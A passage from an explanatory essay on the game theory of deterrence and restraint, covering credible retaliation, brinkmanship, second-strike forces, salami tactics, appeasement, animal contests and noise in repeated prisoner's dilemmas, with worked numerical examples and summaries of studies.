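Making ruin worse doesn't solve the problem. If ruin is worth −100, a small chance of retaliation is enough to frighten the attacker, but the victim has even less reason to retaliate. If the attack leaves the victim with nothing and ruin is also worth nothing, the victim loses nothing by retaliating, so the test allows either choice. An attacker can therefore make retaliation less credible by leaving its victim something to lose.

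### Intending to do what would be wrong

A victim might commit itself in advance by sincerely intending to retaliate. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening retaliation. It has to mean the threat, because its rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

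Kavka drew three surprising conclusions. It can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out, because the intention will probably prevent the disaster. But a rational and good person can't form it, because nobody can rationally intend to do something they know they will have conclusive reasons not to do. It might therefore be right for such a person to corrupt themselves, for example through a re-education programme that teaches them to put revenge above innocent lives.

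One objection is that bluffing would be easier than acquiring the intention to retaliate. Kavka replied that the nation could try to do both, and that when the stakes are this high, even a small improvement in deterrence matters a great deal. He accepted that bluffing is generally promising and that few real situations would fit his conditions exactly.

His argument concerns morality, but a purely self-interested victim faces the same difficulty. In 1984, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that carrying out the threat can itself be rational. In Gauthier's view, if making the threat offered the victim the best prospects, the victim should carry it out when exactly the situation it planned for arises.

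The philosopher David Lewis disagreed. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he argued that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are separate actions, and that the first can be right even if the second is wrong.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence of threats of utter disaster. He compared threats with assurances. Suppose a farmer gets a neighbour's help with the harvest by sincerely promising help in return. Keeping the promise takes work, but the farmer is still better off than if they had never made it. But someone who carries out a failed threat usually ends up worse off than if they had never made it, and they already know from its failure that making it was a mistake.

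Gauthier thought it could be rational to carry out a threat that belongs to a wider policy. Suppose a firm gains 10 a year for eight years by threatening anyone who cuts prices, and then has to fight a price war that costs it 30. It is still 50 ahead, so by Gauthier's standard it has reason to fight. But if carrying out the threat would lose more than the policy had gained or could still gain, a rational agent would not do it, and so could not sincerely make the threat. Self-destruction leaves no later rounds in which to make up the loss, as there can be after ordinary retaliation. Gauthier admitted that a rational agent might therefore be unable to make the one threat that would save it.

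### A victim who does not know what is left

Lewis thought this paradox had little to do with real nuclear forces. After a large attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, whether the enemy had more missiles to fire, or whether a counterattack would stop the war. Retaliation might be pointless, but it might also be the only way to save the survivors. A president could therefore sincerely intend to retaliate if, and only if, it seemed useful at the time, and Lewis thought that intention was frightening enough to deter an attack.

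In the example, the victim may not know that yielding is worth 1 and retaliating is worth 0. The attacker can't be sure what the victim will conclude, and a 1/4 chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

Uncertainty could also lead the victim to give in, and Lewis listed surrender among the choices that might be best. His confidence that deterrence is easy depended partly on his view that Soviet leaders were cautious and partly on the size of the arsenals, because even a counterattack aimed only at unfired missiles would have done terrible damage. A victim with few weapons left could not count on doing that much damage.

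### Leaving retaliation to a machine

Kavka noted that a defender can also hand over control of retaliation to people known to be eager for revenge or to a machine that retaliates automatically. A machine can bring c close to 1 because nobody has to choose ruin after an attack. The machine deters the rival only if the rival knows about it and believes nobody will switch it off.

But such a machine could also fire when there has been no attack. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, discussed suggestions that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen. If a device has a 1 percent chance of firing by accident each year, the chance that it does so within 30 years is

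1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 percent.

If both sides have one, the chance rises to about 45 percent.

Whether the protection is worth that risk depends on how likely an attack would be without the device. Suppose a round is a year and δ = 0.97, so that permanent peace is worth 100 points. A 1 percent yearly risk of accidental ruin reduces this to about 76. Without the device, the victim of an attack would still get 1 point a year. So even if the device prevents every attack, it is worth having only if the yearly chance of an attack without it is above about 1.8 percent.

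We can't tell from the long peace since 1945 whether the risk of accidental war is lower than 1 percent a year. If it were 1 percent, the world would still have a 45 percent chance of getting through 80 years without one. Weiner (2023) contrasts the usual account, in which cooler heads and technical safeguards prevailed in past crises, with Benoît Pelopidas's argument that the world was lucky.

### Anger and honour

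A victim may also retaliate out of anger, even if it gains nothing by doing so. Kavka's example is a small country that deters a larger one because everyone expects it to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. Lewis thought some vengefulness was inseparable from loving one's country, but he did not think this justified killing millions of people who had no say in the attack.

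Honour can give a government two reasons to carry out a threat. If it has staked its reputation on the threat, it may retaliate to protect its credibility in later disputes, but this reason disappears if there will be none. It may also regard keeping its word as a duty, which does not depend on the future. Lewis took such duties seriously but thought they became insignificant when the stakes were high enough.

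Schelling argued that a leader can benefit from not seeming fully rational. Zagare (2023) objects to relying on irrational retaliation. In his view, a theory that combines Schelling's idea with rational deterrence is logically inconsistent, and people can use it to support opposite policies. But people could, without contradiction, calculate before an attack and act out of anger after it. Experiments could partly settle whether they do.

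*On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) tested how people behave after losing a fight. The 206 participants played in pairs. Each player divided an endowment between fighting and producing income, and a lottery picked the winner, with better odds for whoever had spent more on fighting. The winner then decided how much of the loser's income to take. If neither player spent anything on fighting, both kept their endowments.

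In one version, the loser could do nothing. In another, called "scorched earth", the loser could destroy some or all of their own income before the winner chose how much to take. In the "resistance" version, the loser could do so after seeing the winner's demand. These are the averages when players met a new opponent in each round:

| | No destruction possible | Scorched earth | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
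| Share of endowment spent on fighting | 63% | 57% | 46% |
| Share of the loser's income that the winner demanded | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Share of their income that losers destroyed | – | 35% | 25% |
| Final earnings as a share of endowment | 37% | 34% | 47% |

Players who care only about money have nothing to gain from destroying their own income, so in theory the option to do so should make little difference, and everyone should spend half their endowment on fighting. But losers destroyed everything 30 percent of the time under scorched earth and 20 percent of the time under resistance. Fighting clearly fell under resistance, where winners could avoid destruction by demanding less. The smaller drop under scorched earth could be due to chance.

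Anger seems to explain some of the destruction. When winners in the resistance version made their largest demands, averaging about 88 percent, losers destroyed 57 percent of their income. Under scorched earth, losers could expect even larger demands but destroyed only 35 percent. Lacomba and colleagues suggest that an immediate emotion such as anger drives punishment more than expecting unfair treatment does. This supports the idea that victims may retaliate even when they would have decided against it if they had calculated in advance.

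Destruction in the experiment was much milder than mutual ruin, though. A loser facing an 88 percent demand gave up only 12 points for every 100 they destroyed. The winner lost part of the prize but kept their own income, and both players started the next round with a new endowment. Destruction therefore mainly lowered the value of winning, as a fall in the survivor's payoff M does in the earlier model.

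When the same two people played together for ten rounds, the loser's option to destroy did not significantly change how often pairs reached a lasting peace. About 34 percent of pairs did so without the option, 31 percent under scorched earth and 42 percent under resistance. Pairs that had fought made peace only after a round in which one player had spent nothing on fighting. Without the option to destroy, peace followed 44 percent of such rounds if the winner had taken relatively little and 6 percent if the winner had taken more.

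### Threatening a risk instead of ruin

Schelling proposed that a state could get around the credibility problem by threatening a risk of ruin rather than certain ruin. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state would not deliberately start a nuclear war over a disputed province, but it might put forces on alert or send troops into a limited war. Either step could set off events that nobody fully controls.

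Powell treats such a crisis as a contest of *resolve*. A state's resolve is the largest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. In the example, an attacker that prevails gets 4 points a round, while one that backs down gets 3. It will continue at a risk x only if

4(1 − x) ≥ 3,

so its resolve is 25 percent. The defender keeps 3 points if it prevails and 1 if it yields. It will continue if 3(1 − x) ≥ 1, so its resolve is 67 percent.

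The defender can therefore credibly raise the risk to 30 percent. If the attacker then backs down, the defender can expect 2.1 points a round, compared with 1 from yielding. The attacker gets 3 by backing down and would get at most 2.8 by going on. The threat is subgame perfect because neither side ever has to choose certain ruin.

If both states know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one does not start a crisis, because it expects to lose. This holds even if neither knows the other's exact resolve. Powell concludes that crises of this kind happen only when the balance of resolve is uncertain. If victory were worth 10 points to the attacker instead of 4, its resolve would be 70 percent, just above the defender's. A defender that didn't know which of these values applied might keep raising the risk, hoping the attacker would back down.

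States can end up in a war that no one chose even if they are not reckless. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which found that leading officials believed war could come without anyone deliberately deciding to start it. They were willing to accept some risk and used it to influence Soviet choices. Powell adds that Schelling's work was mainly theoretical, and that later research on military command and accidents did more to show how events could get out of control.

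The threat of a final retaliation protects large interests better than small ones. If yielding left the defender with 2.5 points instead of 1, its resolve would fall to 17 percent, below the attacker's 25 percent. An attacker may therefore succeed by taking a little at a time, even if demanding everything at once would fail.

The defender also needs something left to win if it is to risk ruin. In the calculation, it accepts the risk because it can still get back to 3 points a round. If a completed attack has permanently reduced it to 1 point a round, running a further risk gains it nothing. A deliberate threat to run risks can therefore deter the steps that lead up to a decisive blow. After the blow, the attacker instead has to fear that the defender will retaliate by accident, in anger or in the mistaken hope of recovering.

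Schram's model shows why speed matters. At every moment of a conventional war, there is some chance that the war ends and some chance that it turns nuclear by accident, so longer wars are more dangerous. One-sided wars tend to end sooner. If p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n the rate of nuclear accidents and α a measure of how quickly wars end, the chance of a nuclear exchange is

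n/[n + α/(p(1 − p))].

With n = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this chance is 33 percent for evenly matched sides, but only 15 percent if the attacker would win nine conventional wars in ten. If losing would leave that attacker with 1 point a round then, ignoring the cost of fighting, it can expect about 3.1 from attacking, slightly more than the 3 from peace.

The risk of nuclear war can therefore encourage quick, decisive attacks. Schram suggests this may help explain why the Soviet Union suppressed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so forcefully. The same risk can make a defender less willing to fight, so the defender may need more conventional forces to deter an attack than it would if nobody had nuclear weapons.

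*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), a later work by Powell, adds a trade-off between military power and risk to the usual picture of a crisis, in which military strength matters little. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can manage this trade-off if it has a limited conventional operation that would succeed without escalating further than the state wants.

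### Weapons that survive the first strike

None of these commitments matters if the attack destroys the means to retaliate. The chance of retaliation, c, is the chance that enough weapons survive and reach their targets, multiplied by the chance that the victim uses them. If only one attack in five would leave usable weapons, c is at most 20 percent even if the victim is certain to use them, which is below the 25 percent needed in the example.

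A *secure second-strike force* is what strategists call weapons that could still devastate an attacker after its first strike. Suppose a first strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each missile, independently of the others, and one surviving missile is enough to ruin the attacker.

| Number of missiles | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of retaliation if the victim is 50% likely to fire |
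|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | about 50% |

Only the larger force deters an attack, although both victims are equally willing to retaliate. The calculation would be too optimistic if a single failure, such as the loss of all communications, could disable every missile.

When both sides have secure forces, the result is *mutual assured destruction*. Firms are also mutually vulnerable at the bankruptcy-free outputs described by Beviá and colleagues, but a firm that floods the market is ruined by its own losses, without the victim having to do anything.

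Missile defences can also weaken the threat of retaliation. If retaliation would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of reaching the attacker, a defence that works 60 percent of the time reduces that chance to 20 percent. Powell argues that unless a national missile defence is extremely effective, it would probably make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, because the United States would press its interests harder in a crisis.

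Secure forces also reduce the pressure to strike first out of fear. Schram notes that a conventional war can create that pressure by accident, for instance when strikes on an enemy's communications also threaten its control of its nuclear forces.

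## When is it better to absorb a wrong than to answer it?

Most wrongs are much smaller than a nuclear strike. A patrol crosses a border, or a firm keeps part of a payment it should have shared. Reciprocity calls for a penalty, but if each penalty might start a conflict that neither side survives, the victim may do better to absorb the wrong. How much it should absorb depends on the size of that risk, how long the two sides would otherwise keep interacting, and whether a penalty would stop the wrongdoer.

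### What an answer costs

Suppose a player earns 3 points a round from a relationship. Its partner then starts to wrong it, and the player loses c points every round. The player can absorb the wrong and keep 3 − c points a round, or it can retaliate. Retaliation stops the wrong but has a probability r, the escalation risk, of ending in mutual ruin, after which the player earns 0. The numbers are illustrative, and the model ignores any other losses from retaliating.

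If one answer ends the wrong for good, the player gets 3 points a round with probability 1 − r. Answering is better when

3(1 − r) > 3 − c,

which means that c is greater than 3r. At r = 1 percent, any wrong above 0.03 points a round is worth answering. The discount factor δ drops out because a longer future multiplies both sides by the same amount. A player who can settle the matter with one reply should therefore tolerate very little, unless ruin is much worse than having nothing. If ruin is worth −100 a round, the threshold rises to 1.03.

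Now suppose that the wrongdoer starts again in the next round, so the player has to answer every time. At r = 1 percent, let x = 0.99δ. Counting from the next round on, answering every time is worth

3x + 3x² + 3x³ + … = 3x/(1 − x),

while bearing the wrong is worth (3 − c)δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, answering is worth about 24.5 points, and wrongs of up to about 0.28 a round are worth bearing. At δ = 0.99, answering is worth about 148 points, half of the 297 that an undisturbed relationship would bring. Wrongs of up to about 1.5 a round are then worth bearing. For any r, the threshold is 3r/(1 − (1 − r)δ).

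| Escalation risk of each answer | One answer ends the wrong | Answer needed every round, δ = 0.5 | Answer needed every round, δ = 0.9 | Answer needed every round, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1.51 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.03 | 2.52 |

When a conflict can be irreversible, a longer future favours restraint because the risks add up. A player who answers 100 wrongs, with a 1 percent risk of ruin each time, has a 63 percent chance of being ruined. A patient player also cares about the later rounds that ruin would take away.

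Many real answers fall between these two cases and stop the wrong for a while. If each answer stops it for ten rounds, the threshold at δ = 0.99 drops from 1.5 to about 0.29. In *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, Berman, Khadka and colleagues (2024) describe the conflict between Israel and Gaza this way, using incident data to estimate how each side responds to the other's attacks. In their account, both sides punish attacks to keep their threats credible, which discourages larger attacks and produces lulls. This is the usual case for answering a wrong, and it is strong when the lulls are long and r is small.

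### When the fight can be won

Patience had the opposite effect in the wars for a permanent prize, where it made both sides more willing to fight. Its effect depends on what the players get after an irreversible conflict. Suppose escalation leads to a fight that the player wins with probability w, and the winner gets M points a round alone afterward. The thresholds in the table are then proportional to 3 − wM, so they fall as wM rises.

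With even odds and M = 4, a fight is worth 2 points a round on average, so every threshold falls by two-thirds. At δ = 0.99, the player should absorb wrongs of up to 0.5 instead of 1.5. If M is 15, a fight is worth 7.5 points a round, more than the relationship, so the player has a reason to answer even the most trivial wrong in the hope that it will escalate.

A longer future gives a player more reason to hold back if it expects an irreversible conflict to leave it worse off than the relationship would. If the player expects the conflict to leave it better off, a longer future gives it more reason to fight.

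### Taking everything a little at a time

The main objection to restraint is that an exploiter who knows the threshold can take any amount up to it. At δ = 0.99 and r = 1 percent, it can take 1.5 points a round, half of what the victim would otherwise have, and the victim still does best to do nothing. The victim's *exploitability*, meaning how much others can gain at its expense without being punished, grows with its patience. As δ approaches 1, the threshold approaches the full 3 points.

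Even a victim with a low threshold is vulnerable if it judges each wrong separately. Suppose the exploiter permanently takes 0.9 percent of whatever the victim has left in each round. Answering carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything, so no single wrong seems worth answering. After 100 rounds, the victim has 1.2 of its 3 points left, and after 250 it has 0.3.

The victim should instead consider the whole series of steps and how much of it an answer would stop. At δ = 0.99, bearing every step is worth about 156 points. If one answer would end the series permanently, answering is worth about 294, so the victim should answer the first step, even though it is small. But if an answer only undoes the latest step and the exploiter tries again in the next round, answering every time is worth about 148, slightly less than bearing every step. The case for resisting early therefore depends on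 whether resistance stops later steps, not just on small losses adding up.

This way of advancing is called salami tactics, after the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s of cutting off his rivals "like slices of salami". Schelling later described an intruder who begins "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and moves forward by imperceptible degrees. *Salami Tactics* (2021) sets out a formal model of how states do this. The aggressor changes something on the ground without asking, and the victim has to decide whether to accept the change or try to reverse it. A war would now start with the victim's move, so the victim takes on the risk of escalation by responding.

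In the model, the rival gives way when retaliating would hurt it more than losing the influence it expects to save, now and later. Expanding in small steps is most attractive when retaliation is very damaging, each step is easy to take and hard to reverse, and the aggressor expects further demands but the rival does not. The aggressor therefore has reason to present each step as the last. Expansion of this kind may be common. *Salami Tactics* cites research by Dan Altman, which found that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by taking it than by threatening force.

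The United States acquired Florida from Spain piece by piece. President Madison sent agents to stir up revolts and then annexed the districts around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813. In 1818, General Andrew Jackson seized nearly all the remaining Spanish forts, and President Monroe let Spain believe that Jackson had acted on his own. Spain's empire was collapsing, and a war with the United States could have destroyed it, so in 1819 Spain ceded Florida in return for a firm border further west. In 1825, the United States asked newly independent Mexico to move that border.

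Russia's seizures of territory from Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 followed a similar pattern, although in 2014 Russia could expect sanctions. According to the model, expected punishment may not deter an aggressor if the gain is large and unlikely to be reversed. Both cases were chosen for the article because they fitted the model closely, so they show how the tactic works but not how often it succeeds.

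### Paying for peace

Small steps can also work in the victim's favour. In *The slippery slope of concession*, Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine (2009) show that the likely loser of a conflict can always avoid it through a series of small concessions that both sides have reason to keep to. They assume that both sides know the facts, know that the other side knows them, and are equally patient.

*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) explains why concessions to an aggressor should be spread out. An aggressor that has already received one large payment has no reason to keep its promise of peace. If it receives a little in every period, it has a reason to wait for the next payment. Some medieval cities, for example, bought peace from stronger neighbours with yearly payments.

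Such an arrangement can survive even if the payments gradually make the aggressor stronger, as long as neither side is averse to risk. If the sides are risk-averse, it may fail, because the weaker side may dread being wiped out so much that it will not accept a slow loss of power that makes its destruction inevitable. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that such reasoning led rulers such as Louis XVI and the last Russian tsar to refuse compromises with their opponents.

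In the same model, an aggressor can gain more by threatening a risk of war than by threatening war itself. If it can only threaten an all-out war that would hurt it too, the victim can ignore the threat and pay nothing. But an aggressor that can visibly and repeatedly take a small chance of war may be able to extract everything the victim gains from peace, because a 1 percent risk is worth taking if it keeps the payments coming. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" is therefore as useful to a blackmailer as to a defender.

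Restraint also looks worse if an unanswered wrong makes the victim less likely to survive. Suppose each wrong it bears carries a 0.5 percent chance of its destruction, perhaps because it loses ground it needs for its defence. At δ = 0.99 and r = 1 percent, the threshold falls from 1.5 to about 0.76. If bearing a wrong is as dangerous as answering it, the threshold is zero, and even the smallest wrong is worth answering. The threshold depends on how much risk an answer adds, so a victim that assumes restraint is safe will set it too high.

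### Does giving way invite the next challenger?

A victim that gives way may lose more than what it gave up, because others are watching. The standard starting point is Selten's *chain-store paradox*, in which a chain with shops in many towns threatens a price war against anyone who opens a rival shop. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it gives way. By backward induction, the threat fails in every earlier town too.

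Economists found a solution in 1982. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting, it may fight early on even if it doesn't, to keep them from finding out. The same reasoning, applied to states, is the usual argument against appeasement, which means making one-sided concessions in the hope of avoiding a conflict.

Treisman (2004) points out in *Rational Appeasement* that fighting uses up resources. Suppose a state collects 15 points from each of two neighbours as long as they do not challenge it. If it is strong, it can recover the 15 points from a challenger by fighting, which uses up 10 points. But the first fight weakens it so much that a second would recover only 7.5 points.

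If a strong state fights the first challenger, it gains 5 points. The second neighbour then knows that the state would lose more than it gained from another fight, so it challenges too. If the state gives way to the first challenger, it keeps the strength to fight the second. The second neighbour will then hand over its 15 points rather than risk a fight, provided it thinks the state is at least 60 percent likely to be strong. A strong state therefore gains 15 points in total by giving way once, compared with 5 by fighting. Weak states can also give way to the first challenger without revealing that they are weak, since strong states do the same.

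What observers learn from a concession thus depends on how harmful fighting would have been. Treisman's example is a nuclear-armed North Korea. If the United States gave way to it, observers would learn little about whether the United States would fight a country without nuclear weapons. Giving way damages a reputation least when everyone can see that the risk of escalation is high, which is also when restraint is most valuable. It does more damage if the next challenger would be just as dangerous to fight.

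Treisman contrasts imperial Britain, where selective concessions seem to have slowed the empire's decline, with Spain under Philip IV, which fought for its reputation whatever the consequences and declined faster. He also notes that researchers have found only sketchy evidence that states that back down come to seem irresolute. But he accepts that giving way is never rational if the challenger is trying to destroy its victim in a single round.

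### Letting the first attack pass

Often the defender does not know whether an attacker wants one small thing or everything. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) presents this uncertainty as a reason to wait. An attacker can make a small attack and then a larger one. Some attackers will make the small attack whatever the defender threatens, and some of these will then stop. Others are opportunists, who attack only if they expect to gain from it.

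Suppose 20 percent of challengers cannot be deterred from the small attack, and half of these stop after it. A defender that threatens to punish the small attack has to punish all 20 percent. If it threatens equally severe punishment for only the large attack, it deters the opportunists just as well but has to punish only 10 percent of challengers. If each punishment carries the same risk of escalation, waiting for the large attack halves the overall risk.

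Absorbing a small attack works only if the defender's promise to punish a large one is believable. When a weak defender can easily back out of that promise, a strong defender may punish the small attack to show its strength. In that case, a defender that lets the small attack pass reveals its weakness and suffers the larger one. Levine and Ohanian interpret Israel's responses to smaller Hamas attacks this way, and suggest that before October 7, 2023, Hamas may have expected a milder response to a large attack than it got.

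Levine and Ohanian apply the first version of the argument to Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. There was almost no response, and Turkey made no larger attack in the following 49 years. They also defend Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 but declared war over Poland a year later. But they classify each attacker by what it did afterwards, which Chamberlain could not know when he had to choose in 1938, and almost any history would fit one version of the model or the other.

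A more serious gap is the model's assumption that a small attack alone is worth little to an opportunist. Without that assumption, an opportunist could take the small prize, stop before being punished, and come back for another. This is how salami tactics work, so the argument for waiting leaves the main objection to restraint unanswered. Waiting also requires that the defender can still punish after the large attack, which would be impossible if that attack were decisive.

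Keeping the threshold secret partly protects a victim. If an exploiter knows that the victim will tolerate losing up to 1.5 points a round, it takes 1.5. Suppose instead it knows only that the threshold is between 0 and 1.5, with every value equally likely, and that it will gain nothing if the victim answers. Its best choice is then to take 0.75. The victim loses half as much, but there is now a 50 percent chance that it will answer, with the risks that brings. The exploiter can also search for the threshold by trespassing and claiming it was a mistake if the victim reacts, and the victim must then judge whether the claim is true.

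### Why most animals stop short of killing

Animals face similar choices. Males of many snake species wrestle over females without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together but do not strike an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used game theory to show that natural selection can favor such restraint because it benefits the individual. Biologists had previously explained it by saying that serious injuries would harm the species.

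They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. In each move, an animal could fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. One dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning was worth 60 points, a serious injury cost 100, and retreating unhurt cost nothing. A "Mouse" never fights dangerously and runs from anyone who does. A "Hawk" always fights dangerously. A "Retaliator" fights conventionally but answers dangerous moves in kind, and a "Prober-Retaliator" also tries a dangerous move now and then, carrying on if the opponent does not hit back. These are the average scores of four of the strategies, for the animal in the row:

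| | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator | Against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

In a population of Retaliators, no other strategy does better than retaliating, and Hawks do terribly. Maynard Smith and Price called such a strategy *evolutionarily stable*. Yet a Retaliator that meets a Hawk gets the worst score in the table, while a Mouse that runs away gets 19.5. Retaliation works because it keeps Hawks rare, but an animal already facing a Hawk would do better to leave.

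In the simulation, Mice absorb every wrong. They do as well as Retaliators in a population of Retaliators, so nothing stops a few from appearing. But probing is only useful against Mice, so once they make up more than 7 percent of the population, Prober-Retaliators replace Retaliators as the main type. Retreating is the best reply to a Hawk, so an animal also benefits from looking like one. Maynard Smith and Price suggest this is one reason some threat displays resemble uncontrollable rage.

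Two changes to the numbers made Hawk the best strategy. One raised the chance of injury from a single dangerous move from 10 to 90 percent, which favours whoever strikes first. The other made the penalty for retreating as large as the penalty for serious injury, as it would be for an animal whose offspring all depend on the only fight of its life. Conversely, raising the penalty for injury to 500 points, as for a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, favoured caution even more.

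Other researchers soon questioned whether the figures made Retaliator stable. In *Game theory in biology*, a review 50 years later, Leimar and McNamara (2023) conclude that whether animals fight dangerously depends mainly on how much of their reproductive future they would be risking, not on the threat of retaliation. Enquist and Leimar (1990) had developed this idea in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, using a model where a fight ends when one animal gives up or dies. For unrelated animals, fatal fighting can evolve when the prize is worth more than the rest of the animal's future.

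Later observations mostly agree. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, and at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig fight dangerously, and a comparison across species found more severe injuries where fewer females emerge per fig. This comparison is better evidence than any single species because it shows violence changing with the stakes. Leimar and McNamara also report that a version of the model fitted data on fights between male bowl and doily spiders, including whether fights ended in lethal injury or with one spider giving up. Males of the wasp *Anastatus disparis*, which also kill each other, live only five to eight days in the field, according to *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis*.

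The ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* seems to break the rule. When a colony loses its queen, it raises a few replacements, all full sisters, and the first-born normally takes over. The later ones have almost no other chance to reproduce, and the workers eventually kill them, so they have nothing of their own to lose by fighting. Yet they still give way to the first-born, even when experimenters have removed one of her mandibles.

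Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, suggest that a queen may give way to her sister because a fight could kill them both. Full sisters in this species share three quarters of their genes by descent, so a queen that gives way still gets 75 percent of the colony's value through her sister. With an even chance of winning, fighting would be worth 87.5 percent on average if one of the two always survived. Giving way is better if the chance that both die is more than one in seven.

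The danger of mutual ruin restrains the younger queen only because she benefits if her sister survives. An unrelated queen would gain nothing by giving way, so she would do better to fight if she had any chance of winning. Ant queens that start a nest together are usually unrelated, and they do fight. Cronin and Monnin caution that the younger sister's restraint may not be her own strategy, since the workers that feed her as a larva, or perhaps the older queen, may be manipulating her.

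## What should a player do when the attack may be a false alarm?

An apparent attack may be an error, although a victim deciding whether to absorb it usually assumes that it was real. For example, a patrol may cross a border because its map is bad, or a warning system may report missiles that do not exist. Game theorists call such errors *noise*. They distinguish errors of implementation, in which a player does something it did not intend, from errors of perception, in which it misreads what the other player did. Players in ordinary repeated games can repair the damage in several ways, but all of them require later rounds.

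### How one mistake spreads

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them, A, defects by accident. In the next round B retaliates, while A copies B's last move and cooperates. Then A retaliates and B cooperates, and they keep alternating. Each player earns 5 and 0 points in turn, an average of 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. *The Social Life of Automata* (Sigmund, 1998) points out that a second mistake can restore cooperation but can just as easily lead to mutual defection.

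Over a very long game, the two players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves, so each averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round. Making mistakes rarer does not change this average. The players take longer to fall into a run of retaliation, but they also take longer to get out, because only another mistake can end it. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a similar result for whole populations. If players follow fixed rules based only on the partner's last move, any error at all removes the advantage that repeated play gives to cooperation.

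Grim trigger does even worse, since one move misread as a defection ends cooperation for good. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, calls it a very dangerous strategy for its user. It scored lowest of the 39 entries in his second tournament that were never the first to defect. It did badly even without noise because some opponents occasionally defected to see what they could get away with.

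### Generosity and contrition

One option is *generous tit-for-tat*, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1992. A player using it always cooperates after the other player cooperates but retaliates after only some defections. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a version in which the player retaliates after two-thirds of them. After a mistake, two such players retaliate twice on average before they return to cooperation.

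Retaliating against two-thirds of defections is just enough to deter a very patient opponent. Someone who defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 points immediately. In the next round, they lose 3 points with probability 2/3, or 2 points on average. Less patient opponents give that later loss less weight, so a player must retaliate more often to deter them. The player can leave at most 26 percent of defections unpunished at δ = 0.9, and none at δ = 2/3.

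The other repair is *contrite tit-for-tat*, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. Players keep track of who is in good standing. A player who defects without provocation, even by mistake, loses good standing and accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. After that, both players cooperate again.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity and contrition as ways to handle errors of implementation. Generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to noise. Contrition does even better against players who have adapted, because it restores cooperation quickly without leaving the player open to exploitation.

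Contrition does not repair a false alarm, though, because the error is one of perception. If A wrongly believes that B defected, A punishes B and sees no reason to be contrite. B has done nothing wrong, so it treats the punishment as an unprovoked attack. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the two then retaliate against each other just as tit-for-tat players would, each believing the other started it. Generosity still helps, because a generous player may let the imagined defection pass.

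It also matters whether the players know that a misreading has happened. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of repeated encounters, cooperation eventually returns if misreadings are public. But if a player does not know when its rival has misread it, the two sides can end up in permanent conflict.

### Slow to anger

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people play when chance sometimes reverses their choices, using 384 participants at Harvard. In each round, a player could pay 2 points to give the partner 3 to 8 points, depending on the version. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In the main versions, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

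When the benefit was 3 points, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 percent of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated between 49 and 61 percent of the time. The researchers also varied the error rate while keeping the benefit at 8 points:

| | No errors | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
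| Returned to cooperation after starting to punish | 19% | 47% | 32% |

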